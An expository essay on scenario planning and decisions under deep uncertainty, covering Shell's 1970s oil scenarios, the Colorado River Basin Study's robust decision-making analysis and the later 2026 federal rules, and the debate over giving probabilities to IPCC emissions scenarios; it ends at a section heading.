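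Wack therefore started by separating what was already determined from what was uncertain. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, high water is certain to reach Rishikesh, in the foothills, within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. For oil, his team worked out what each producing country would want. Oil companies hoped Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. It had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend that much income, and money in the bank would lose value to inflation, so it would be better off leaving the oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and badly needed money, but its reserves were far smaller. No country had both the oil and a good reason to pump it as fast as customers wanted, and spare capacity was running out. Wack concluded that a steep price rise was coming, and that only its date, its size and people's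 reactions were uncertain.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. These scenarios differed in whether consuming countries then left the problem to private companies, intervened, or found no solution. The B family described the future managers expected, with enough oil for everyone, and what would have to happen for it to come about.

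One B scenario needed three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil province, producers willing to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's explorers gave each of the four provinces a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If those chances were independent, the probability that all four would succeed was 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

Wack wanted to change the assumptions behind managers' decisions. In 1973 he dropped the B family and made the disruption the expected future. He added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late, roughly the times needed to bring a new plant into service and to pay it off. Managers could use these to estimate how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come when expected.

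Planners can easily mistake an assumption for a predetermined fact. EPRI Journal (1978), the magazine of the utilities' research institute, called rising demand for power "already built in" because children already born would form new households and join the workforce. Those births largely settled the number of future adults, but how much electricity each would use was still uncertain. Even so, quantities seem easier to forecast than prices. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reviewed its forecasts from 1994 to 2017 and found an average error of 9.5% for petroleum consumption and 41.5% for the price of imported oil.

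### What Shell foresaw and what it did

In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Its old planning documents support part of this claim. The planners foresaw that power would move from oil consumers to producers and that prices would jump, but they did not foresee the war and expected the disruption two years later than it came.

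Shell's scenarios also underestimated the size of the 1973 oil shock. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, examines the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. The highest price in any of the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, about half of what buyers were paying a year later. Wack recalled that by 1973 his team considered the disruption certain, but in May of that year Shell's planners described their crisis scenario as "an extreme assumption".

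It is harder to establish what Shell did differently. Shell warned governments, but Turnbull notes that other oil companies did too. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentations in the months after them, and says the events of October 1973 convinced the rest. He credits the scenarios with helping Shell to decentralise and to prepare for a deeper recession.

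Cardoso and Emes (2014), in *The Use and Value of Scenario Planning*, repeat a stronger version, in which Shell's executives recognised the war as the start of the crisis scenario, stockpiled oil and changed their refinery investments before the embargo, and so outperformed their competitors. But the war began on 6 October and the Arab producers announced their cuts on 17 October. Shell could have bought some oil in those eleven days, but it could hardly have changed its refineries.

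The investment that Shell's planners linked most directly to scenarios turned out badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new type of reactor. In 1981 it sold its share back, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. Shell's scenarios and the utilities' trend lines had both led to heavy losses on nuclear power.

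Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Turnbull reports that another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, doubts that they affected Shell's operations, but Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show that they did. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell also used scenarios to promote a future in which oil companies still had a leading role, at a time when producers and environmentalists were calling oil a limited resource. If so, some of the scenarios were partly meant to persuade outsiders, and a planner should be wary of using them as neutral tests.

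### One famous success in 34 rounds

Shell's 1973 success is also one case selected from many. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios, and most people outside the company have heard of one or two. If each round had a 5% chance of matching a major event by luck, the chance of at least one match in 34 rounds would be more than 80%.

Shell's scenarios also missed major events. Shell built a large energy model for its 2007 scenarios, but the model did not fit three developments of the next few years: the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Scenario planners reply that a scenario is not a prediction, so it does not fail when something else happens. That is reasonable, but it also means they cannot count 1973 as a success just because something like their scenario happened.

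For *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. Both had worked at Shell, yet they found "no solid examples" of the company anticipating the future better than others. They defend the method on the grounds that it exposes hidden assumptions and helps people adapt quickly in a crisis.

Wack's best defence against the suggestion that his team made a lucky guess is the reasoning behind the 1972 scenarios. The team explained why oil prices would rise, and anyone could have checked its figures for Saudi reserves or American imports before the embargo. But this analysis supports careful study of the oil market more than it supports writing several scenarios.

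### Plausible or probable

Wack and his colleague Ted Newland asked only that a scenario be plausible and refused to give it a probability. Shell's own experience gave them a reason. In January 1971 the company had produced "A Probabilistic Approach", a study of how much governments would take from oil exports. According to Jefferson, the study apparently allowed for no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. The probabilities covered only the prices people could imagine, which was far too narrow a range.

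They also worried that managers who heard that one scenario had a 60% chance might plan for that one and forget the others. Even without odds, managers who received three scenarios tended to take the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 Shell normally offered two. Kees van der Heijden, in *Scenarios strategy and strategy process*, wants planners to recognise when it is no longer worth trying to work out what will happen, and to ask "What do we do if...?" instead.

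G. L. S. Shackle, the economist who imagined the cricket captains, had a theory that suits this practice. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* quotes a letter in which he told Jefferson of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. Shackle asked how much an outcome would surprise a person, instead of how probable it was. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%. Three rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising, and adding a fourth doesn't make them any more surprising, which is convenient for planners who know that their list is incomplete.

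A drawback of Shackle's theory is that it treats a chain of events as only as surprising as its most surprising link. A story with twenty ordinary steps is therefore perfectly plausible, even if the chance of all twenty happening is tiny. Planners can use plausibility to judge whether a future deserves some thought, but not to decide how much money to spend on it.

For that reason other planners assign probabilities. In trend impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon developed in the 1970s, they extend a trend, then list events that could change it and estimate the probability and effect of each. Suppose a utility in 1972 had given a 25% chance to a lasting rise in energy prices that would cut demand growth from 7.1% to 2.6% a year. The expected growth in demand over ten years would have fallen only from 99% to 81%. But the utility would also have seen a one-in-four chance that demand would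 grow by just 29%, and could have asked whether its building programme would survive that.

Gordon and Olaf Helmer had already developed cross-impact analysis at RAND in the 1960s. Here experts also judge how one event changes the chance of another. Suppose they give an oil embargo a 20% chance and a recession a 30% chance. They add that a recession has an 80% chance if there is an embargo and a 25% chance if there is not. The overall chance of a recession should then be

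0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 36%,

so at least one of their figures has to change. Planners who write plausible stories have no such check, though the check cannot show which figure is wrong.

In practice the two schools are closer than they sound. Wack called the A family "the most likely outcome" and used the 30% estimates to dismiss the three miracles. He judged likelihood when he chose which scenarios to keep, but gave no odds for the ones he kept. That works if managers want a plan that survives every remaining scenario. But if one scenario favours a new refinery and another makes it worthless, somebody has to weigh the two, and Fitzsimmons's objection to unstated rankings applies again. Climate researchers later had much the same dispute about emissions.

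### Why a detailed story seems likely

People tend to believe detailed stories too readily. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that American oil consumption would fall by 30% the next year. They asked another group how probable it was that the price of oil would rise dramatically and consumption would fall by 30%. On average, the second group gave a higher probability, even though a fall in consumption with a price rise cannot be more probable than a fall for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The price rise gives a reason for the fall in consumption, which makes the fall easier to imagine.

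Scenario writers add reasons of this kind on purpose, and whether this helps depends on what the reader already believed. Suppose slow growth in electricity demand has a 25% chance, with an oil embargo accounting for 10 of those 25 percentage points. A utility director who has never seriously considered slow growth might give it a 2% chance. If reading a vivid account of an embargo raises that estimate to 30%, the director's error falls from 23 percentage points to 5. But a director who already gave slow growth a 25% chance would become less accurate, because the account would push the estimate too high.

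The embargo story can also distract the director from other causes of slow growth, such as a recession or better insulation. The director might then stockpile fuel, which would help in an embargo but not with surplus power stations.

### Experiments on scenario planning

Many companies use scenarios, but few researchers have tested whether doing so improves their decisions. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that formal work on the future helped firms notice change, interpret it, influence others and learn. Such a survey cannot show whether the firms chose better investments, or whether well-run firms are more likely to do this kind of work. According to an article in strategy+business, most companies struggle to turn their scenarios into decisions.

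In their review, Spaniol and Rowland complain that scholars have deplored the field's lack of theory and confusion of methods for more than a decade, and have responded by adding more theories and classifications. One remedy they suggest is much more empirical work to find out which methods are worth keeping. They name a few existing studies, including experiments with business students on overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993. His results suggested that scenarios can lead people to widen ranges that are too narrow, as the utilities' ranges were in the early 1970s.

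Shardul Phadnis and colleagues came closer to real planning in field experiments published in 2015. They asked working transport experts to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. Using several scenarios did not change the experts' confidence overall, contrary to what earlier laboratory work had suggested. The experts rated an investment higher or lower depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just used, so whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the result. After using several scenarios, the experts tended to favour more flexible investments.

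The experiments could not show whether those investments would turn out better, because that would take decades. A preference for flexibility would have helped the Washington utilities, which committed to five large stations before they knew whether demand would keep growing. But flexibility costs money when the old trend continues, as in the electricity company's choice between a large station and a small one.

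## The Colorado River: testing plans against many futures

Water managers can commit themselves for even longer than electricity companies. In November 1922, negotiators for seven western states signed a compact dividing the Colorado River, and its terms still bind those states. The compact split the river at Lee Ferry in northern Arizona and gave the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) 7.5 million acre-feet a year each. An acre-foot, the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, is about 1,230 cubic metres. In 1944 the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year, bringing the total to 16.5 million.

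The negotiators had only about two decades of flow measurements, from an unusually wet period, and thought the river carried more than 16 million acre-feet a year at Lee Ferry. Its natural flow there (the flow without dams and diversions) has averaged about 15 million over the past century and a little over 12 million since 2000.

Even in a stable climate, an estimate from such a short record would have been unreliable. The river's annual flow typically differs from its average by about 4.3 million acre-feet. If each year's flow were independent of the others, a twenty-year average would typically be wrong by about 4.3/√20, or 1 million acre-feet. But wet and dry years tend to come in runs, so the error can easily be larger.

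The compact also guaranteed the Lower Basin a fixed amount of water instead of a share. The Upper Basin must not reduce the flow at Lee Ferry below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. If the river carries 15 million a year, the Upper Basin has 7.5 million left to use, but if it carries 12 million, only 4.5 million is left. A 20% fall in the river's flow therefore cuts the Upper Basin's supply by 40%. Lawyers still dispute whether the Upper Basin would have to make up a shortfall caused by drought rather than its own use.

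For decades, two large reservoirs, Lake Powell above Lee Ferry and Lake Mead below it, kept this problem from becoming urgent. According to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), the river's reservoirs hold roughly four years of flow when full.

### The assumption of a stable climate

Engineers have traditionally planned dams and water supplies by assuming stationarity, which means that river flows vary around an unchanging average and within an unchanging range. If this is true, past flows are a good reference class for future ones. A planner can run a model of the reservoirs with the recorded flows starting in 1906, then again starting in 1907, and so on, going back to the beginning of the record when a run reaches its end. Planners commonly treat these runs as equally likely.

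In *Stationarity Is Dead* (*Science*, 2008), the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues argued that planners should stop making this assumption by default. Human-caused warming was changing rainfall, evaporation and river flow, and even large cuts in emissions would not soon restore the old conditions. Milly and colleagues still wanted to use probabilities, but with new statistical models in which the average and spread of river flows could change over time.

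Other hydrologists defended the old assumption, at least as a starting point. In 2015 Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby pointed out that a model with changing averages requires estimating more quantities from the same short record. Its estimates of floods and other extremes can therefore be less reliable than the simpler model's, even if the climate is changing.

The 1922 Colorado River negotiators would have been wrong under either view, because their record of the river's flow was too short. Researchers have since used the widths of tree rings to estimate the flow over nearly 1,250 years, and found droughts that are not in the measured record. Warming could also cause a trend break, which no amount of past data can rule out.

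### Building 23,508 futures

In January 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, began a study with the seven states of how the system would cope up to 2060. It used robust decision making, a method developed at RAND. In the usual approach, analysts first agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe their alternative as running the analysis backward. The analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. They work in four steps:

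1. They agree with the people making the decision on the goals, the plans to test and the main uncertainties.
2. They run each plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails.
4. They compare ways of preventing those failures, then return to the first step with any new plans worth testing.

The first plan was to keep managing the river as before. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), usually called the Basin Study, used about a hundred measures of performance, including electricity, boating and wildlife. Two were especially important. The plan failed in the Upper Basin if less than 75 million acre-feet passed Lee Ferry in ten years. It failed in the Lower Basin if Lake Mead dropped below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month, because at the time southern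 Nevada's water authority could not pump from below that level.

The analysts took possible river flows from four sources.

| Source of flows | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| **Measured record** of about a century | 103 |
| **Tree-ring record** of nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 |
| **Blend**, with wet and dry spells patterned on the tree rings and flows closer to modern ones | 500 |
| **Climate models** | 112 |

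They combined each of these 1,959 sequences with each of six demand projections and each of two sets of rules for the reservoirs after 2026, which made 23,508 futures. For each future, the model simulated 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month.

Reclamation did not assign probabilities to these futures. It was willing to treat sequences drawn from the measured record as equally likely, but saw no theoretical reason to do the same for sequences from climate models, because their number depended on which research teams had supplied results. It also had no agreed way to weigh one source of sequences against another.

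Under existing management, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once in 47% of the runs, and the flow past Lee Ferry fell short at least once in 19%.

### What the failures have in common

Analysts use a computer search called scenario discovery to describe thousands of failed runs in a few words. RAND's usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm begins with a "box" that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice from each end of each variable, such as the wettest 5% of runs or the 5% with the lowest demand, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this many times.

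Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that fail. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail. The original box contains all 100 runs, so its coverage is 100% and its density is 20%. After several cuts, the box might contain 24 runs, including 17 failures, which gives it a coverage of 85% and a density of 71%. More cuts might leave 12 runs, including 11 failures, which raises density to 92% but lowers coverage to 55%. Analysts choose one box from the whole series the algorithm produces. They also prefer a box with few conditions, because people can understand and remember it.

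For the Lee Ferry shortfall, two conditions were enough:

- the river's natural flow averaged less than 13.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2060;
- its driest eight years in a row averaged less than 11.2 million.

Out of every 1,000 runs, 190 failed. This box contained 162 of those failures, a coverage of 85%. It contained about 186 runs in total, so its density was 87%. Only 28 of the 814 runs outside it failed. The level of demand and the choice of reservoir rules after 2026 made too little difference to appear in the description.

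Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet under milder conditions. The main ones were a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, only slightly less than the past century's average, and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. In the climate-model futures, which were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, these low flows occurred when rain and snow stayed below 105% of their historical average. An increase of less than 5% would therefore not make up for the effects of heat.

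A manager who waits for the conditions in these descriptions to be met will act far too late, because nobody will know the average flow from 2012 to 2060 until 2060. The study instead based the timing of action on signposts that managers can check every year, such as the levels of the two lakes and the flow over the previous five years.

### Comparing ways to prevent failure

The participants assembled four portfolios of possible measures, such as saving water in cities and on farms, recycling wastewater and desalinating seawater. Portfolio B favoured the measures most certain to yield water, and Portfolio C favoured those that used little energy and did less environmental harm. Portfolio A included every measure in B or C, and Portfolio D included only those in both. In the model, managers added the next measure when a signpost crossed a set level. London's flood planners developed this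 approach in more detail.

The table shows the share of years from 2041 to 2060 in which each goal failed, across all the futures.

| | Existing management | A: everything | B: reliable supply | C: environment | D: shared measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee Ferry shortfall** | 7% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| **Lake Mead below 1,000 feet** | 19% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Any of the portfolios would have prevented most of the failures. They differed more in cost. By 2060 the median cost ranged from about $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year if flows resembled the measured record, and from $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion in the climate-model futures. Portfolio C did better than B for the Upper Basin in the climate-model futures because it included a bank for storing conserved water there, but it did worse for Lake Mead.

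Some measures were worthwhile in almost any future. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective. The states could start with these without agreeing on how dry the river would become.

An earlier RAND project for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, shows how much adjusting a plan can help. Lempert and colleagues tested the agency's fixed 25-year plan in 200 cases, and it cost at least 20% more than expected in nearly 120 of them. Costs were high only when three things happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. If the agency kept the same early steps but compared supply with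 demand every five years and made corrections, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30. The agency chose an adjustable plan with more water recycling and storage, which was too expensive in only 25 cases.

### How likely would the failure have to be?

No portfolio protected the Colorado in every future, so the states still had to decide how much to spend on preventing a severe decline that might never come. The right amount depends on how likely the decline is. Analysts using robust decision making consider that likelihood at the end, by asking what someone would have to believe about it to prefer one plan to another. This is similar to calculating a break-even probability.

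Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two largely determined whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. RAND drew a chart with these quantities as its axes and shaded the area in which the guarantee saved money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a huge attack. At almost any other level of payment, the guarantee saved money over a wide range of attack probabilities. Congress renewed it, though this doesn't show that the chart changed any votes.

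Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts on the Basin Study, did a similar analysis for the Colorado in 2015. He found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow is around 30% or more, the measures in the Basin Study will probably not be enough. The states would then need larger changes, such as water markets, new ways of pricing water or new technology. As with the power station, people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do if their estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

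Bloom also worked out how planners' opinions should change as they see more of the river's flow. Suppose a planner gives a severe decline a 20% chance. A very dry decade has an 80% chance of occurring if the decline is under way and a 30% chance if it is not. After such a decade, the planner's probability should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%,

which is past Bloom's threshold. A colleague who started at 5% would have reached only 12%. They have seen the same evidence and still disagree about what to do, and it might take another dry decade to bring them together. If large projects take ten or twenty years to build, the states may have to choose before then.

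### New rules after 2026

Reclamation used methods for deep uncertainty again when it reviewed the states' rules for sharing shortages, which were adopted in 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) explains that these methods suit the basin because the drought had been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand varied widely, and the people who depended on the river had conflicting priorities. Reclamation put a tool online that let these people design rules for the two reservoirs and test them in many futures. In its draft environmental review, published in January 2026, it compared the proposed rules by how often each met certain goals across a large set of futures, and looked for the flows at which each would fail.

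The states still could not agree. By the end of 2025 the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty. In June 2026, Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not reach a deal. Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, calls that water year the river's worst on record. Reclamation released the final environmental review in July (Cohen, 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*).

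Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum signed the decision on 21 August, although the states had not reached a deal (Winslow, 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026), in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, describes a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations, with detailed guidelines for only the first two years. Both lakes had reached record lows in the preceding weeks, and together they held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

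The federal plan makes steep cuts in the Lower Basin but relies on voluntary reductions in the Upper Basin (Bolster, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*, 2026). The federal government has more power in the Lower Basin, where the secretary of the interior also acts as water master (Congressional Research Service, *Management of the Colorado River*). Opponents can now challenge the decision in court (KUNC, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*, 2026).

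Setting detailed rules for two years within a looser ten-year framework makes sense because nobody can forecast the river a decade ahead. But it also leaves cities and farmers unsure how much water they will lose after 2028, and that uncertainty may be due as much to the failed talks as to the weather.

Lempert and colleagues recommend their method partly because it can prevent the deadlock that arises when people argue about forecasts instead of solutions. The seven states took part in the Basin Study and had more than a decade to get used to this kind of analysis, but they still deadlocked. They mainly disagreed about who should give up water. That disagreement also counts as deep uncertainty, but a model can only show the effects of each way of dividing the cuts. The talks might have gone worse without a shared analysis, though there is no way to check.

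### Probabilities hidden in the sample

Reclamation warned readers not to treat the percentages in the Basin Study as chances, but that advice is hard to follow. In 31% of the runs, Lake Mead fell below 1,050 feet at some point by 2026, and the lake did fall below that level in 2022. If the 31% was never a forecast, the 2022 drop is little evidence of whether the analysts chose a good sample, but a reader who took it as a forecast might ask whether it was too low.

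The percentages depend on how many futures come from each source. To stop the 1,244 tree-ring sequences from dominating, Reclamation copied results from the other three sources until all four had equal weight. With fast growth in demand, the share of runs with a Lee Ferry shortfall in 2060 was about 25% for the climate models, 8% for the blend, and 1% for each of the other two. Different weights would give the following overall figures.

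| Weighting | Runs with a shortfall in 2060 |
|---|---|
| **Every sequence counts once** | 4% |
| **Every source counts equally** | 9% |
| **Only the climate models count** | 25% |

Weighting the four sources equally has the same effect on the total as assuming that each has a 25% chance of being right. The share of failures also depends on the range of flows the analysts chose. Long-run average flows in the study ran from 10 million to 18.5 million acre-feet, and adding a few hundred sequences at 20 million would have lowered that share. RAND's defence planners faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they scored military forces by the share of simulated wars each force won.

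Reclamation replies that it used the results only to compare plans and to find the conditions in which they fail. It repeated the search for failure conditions with other weights and found only modest differences. This is a good answer for the search, because the flow at which Lake Mead drops below 1,000 feet depends on the lake, the dams and the demand for water, and hardly at all on how often that flow appears in the sample.

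It is less convincing for the choice between portfolios. Portfolio C's advantage over B in the Upper Basin was clearest in the climate-model futures, so giving those futures more weight favors C. To account for this, RAND's analysts can try several sets of probabilities and report where the preferred plan changes, as Bloom did.

The word "robust" also needs a definition. One plan might meet its goals in 90 futures out of 100 and fail disastrously in the other ten, while another meets them in 80 and narrowly misses in the rest. The first is more robust if analysts count successes, but the second may be more robust under minimax regret. Some researchers working on the Colorado suggest letting people choose the measure after they have seen how it affects the results. People then understand the consequences of their choice, but they can also pick whichever measure favours the plan they already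 wanted.

### Futures outside the model

A search through 23,508 futures can find only failures that the model can produce. Reclamation acknowledged that its model significantly underestimated shortages in the Upper Basin, because many of them occur on small tributaries. In the driest tenth of the climate-model runs, Lake Powell fell to about 3,400 feet, 90 feet below the level its turbines need. At that level water can leave the dam only through outlet pipes, and in 2023 engineers found damage in these pipes after a large release. Managers will probably hold water back long before the lake falls that far, which would bring shortages downstream sooner than in the model.

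The Basin Study also failed to anticipate how the rules would change. It treated the end of the 2007 guidelines as a branching point where the states would either extend them to 2060 or go back to the earlier way of running the reservoirs. In 2019 the states agreed to extra cuts, and in 2026 the federal government imposed a new framework. Neither branch included these changes, even though planners had known for nearly twenty years when the guidelines would end.

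RAND analysts were arguing about the value of such models long before the Basin Study. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands to expel an Argentine force, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to forecast the war with the combat simulations they had built. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. The developers of robust decision making now answer that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them.

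This answer works only if the model predicts roughly the right consequences from the assumptions it is given. That is easier for the Colorado model than for a combat simulation, because much of it adds up the water entering and leaving each reservoir. The Colorado model is weakest at predicting what people will do, such as whether the states will sue or how soon an official will cut releases to protect a dam.

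The study's findings apply to some futures it didn't model, because it defines the failure conditions by the river's flow, not by what causes it. If forest fires or dust on the snow reduced the river to 12 million acre-feet a year, the warning about averages below 13.8 million would still apply, even if nobody had simulated either. But analysts have to add a change in the law or a damaged outlet pipe to the model and run the plans again. The method allows for this by returning to its first step. The federal government will have a reason to do so before the end of 2028, when the first guidelines expire and it needs new ones suited to the amount of water in the lakes at that time.

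## Greenhouse gas emissions to 2100: the dispute over probabilities for scenarios

All 112 climate-model sequences in the Colorado study depended on an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit this century. Climate models cannot predict these emissions, which depend on population, wealth, fuel use and government decisions. Researchers therefore write emissions scenarios and then run climate models on them. For 25 years they have disagreed about whether to give those scenarios probabilities.

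### Forty scenarios without odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The writing team started from four storylines, or short accounts of how the world might develop. The storylines differ in whether countries converge or develop separately, and whether people put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. Modellers then worked out the emissions each storyline would produce.

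In the main scenario for storyline A2, a divided world with a fast-growing population, emissions reach about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100. In the main scenario for B1, a cooperative world with clean technology, they fall to about 19 billion. For comparison, *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 38 billion tonnes this year, almost the same as in 2025.

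None of the scenarios included new climate policies. The IPCC called them "equally sound", said none was a best guess or "business as usual", and gave none a probability. The team chose four storylines partly because an even number left no middle one that readers might mistake for a forecast, much as Shell had settled on two. The team also left out surprises and disasters that were hard to model.

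The following year the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without giving probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the American climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that users would supply their own probabilities, either by picking scenarios arbitrarily or by treating all of them as equally likely. He later added that it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is. Experts' probabilities would also be subjective, but he thought experts were better placed to judge than their readers.

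Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that social systems are fundamentally different from natural ones. According to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), they argued that asking experts for probabilities in a state of ignorance would hide the uncertainty behind "spuriously constructed expert opinion". Schneider answered that in both kinds of system, people often have to estimate probabilities for things they cannot measure.

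Schneider was right about how users would treat scenarios without probabilities. Within months, two climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, gave the scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Another group used a different method and got 1.1 to 4.5°C. A quarter-century later, *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) finds that scenarios still usually come without likelihoods, and that most studies either pick a few or treat them all equally. But none of this shows that the experts' probabilities would have been any good.

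### The probability of a point and of a range

One argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that no scenario will ever come exactly true. Suppose that emissions in 2100 follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 billion tonnes and a standard deviation of 20 billion. The chance that they equal exactly 40 billion tonnes is zero, and the chance that they fall within 0.1 billion tonnes of it is 0.4%. Matching a full scenario that closely is even less likely, because it also specifies emissions in every earlier decade, along with population, incomes and fuels. But the chance that emissions in 2100 fall within 10 billion tonnes of 40 billion is 38%.

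Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in 2004 that a single scenario has an infinitesimal probability, but that people can judge one cluster of similar scenarios more or less likely than another (summarised in IPCC 2007). *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, similarly suggests reading each scenario as a "thick slice" of the future, made up of all the outcomes closer to it than to any other scenario in the set.

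A slice's probability depends on the other scenarios, however. In a set whose scenarios end at 20, 50 and 110 billion tonnes, the top one stands for everything above 80 billion, the halfway point between it and its neighbour. On the same bell curve, that slice has a 2.3% chance. If someone adds a scenario at 80 billion, the halfway point moves up to 95 billion and the top scenario's chance falls to 0.3%, even though the bell curve has not changed. Forecasters can avoid this by giving the chance that emissions will exceed a stated level, which stays the same however many scenarios there are.

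That works for a quantity such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, but not for a storyline. Nobody has defined how far countries must converge before the world counts as B1 instead of A2, so two people who give B1 a 30% chance may mean different things. *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly produces one or two numbers, and weakest when it is a complex narrative. Mort Webster, a co-author, had already argued for probabilities, but the conclusion seems fair to both sides. It also counts against the IPCC's decision not to give probabilities, because most users took the emissions figures and ignored the storylines.

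### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An emissions forecast may affect emissions, whereas a rain forecast does not affect the rain. Suppose that governments will make deep cuts if scientists put the chance of very high emissions above 50%, and will otherwise do little. The chance is 20% with the cuts and 60% without them. If the scientists publish 60%, governments make the cuts and the chance falls to 20%. If they publish 20%, governments do little and the chance rises to 60%. Any other single figure would also be wrong, because the chance can only be 20% or 60%.

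A correct forecast can still be possible if governments respond more gradually. Suppose the true chance is 60% minus half of the published figure. Publishing 60% would then lower the chance to 30%, but a published figure of 40% would be correct. To find that figure, the scientists would have to know how strongly governments respond to forecasts.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional probabilities, 20% with deep cuts and 60% without. Both remain correct whatever governments do, and a government deciding whether to make the cuts needs to compare them. A single probability could mislead it. If forecasters give high emissions a low probability because they expect strict policies, a government might conclude that strict policies are unnecessary, even though the low probability depends on them.

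Readers with little control over emissions do not have this difficulty. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) points out that the world's governments together have considerable control over emissions, a single government has some, and a business has little or none. The manager of a port can therefore treat climate policy as an outside uncertainty and use ordinary probabilities that account for it. The same probability of high emissions could be useful to the port manager but misleading to governments at a climate summit.

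*Global-Change Scenarios* also doubts that the effect is strong. For the effect to be strong, a forecast would have to change its readers' behaviour a great deal, and those readers would need great influence over global emissions. A frightening scenario published without probabilities could also change policy, so leaving them out doesn't remove the effect.

### Climate sensitivity and the future of coal

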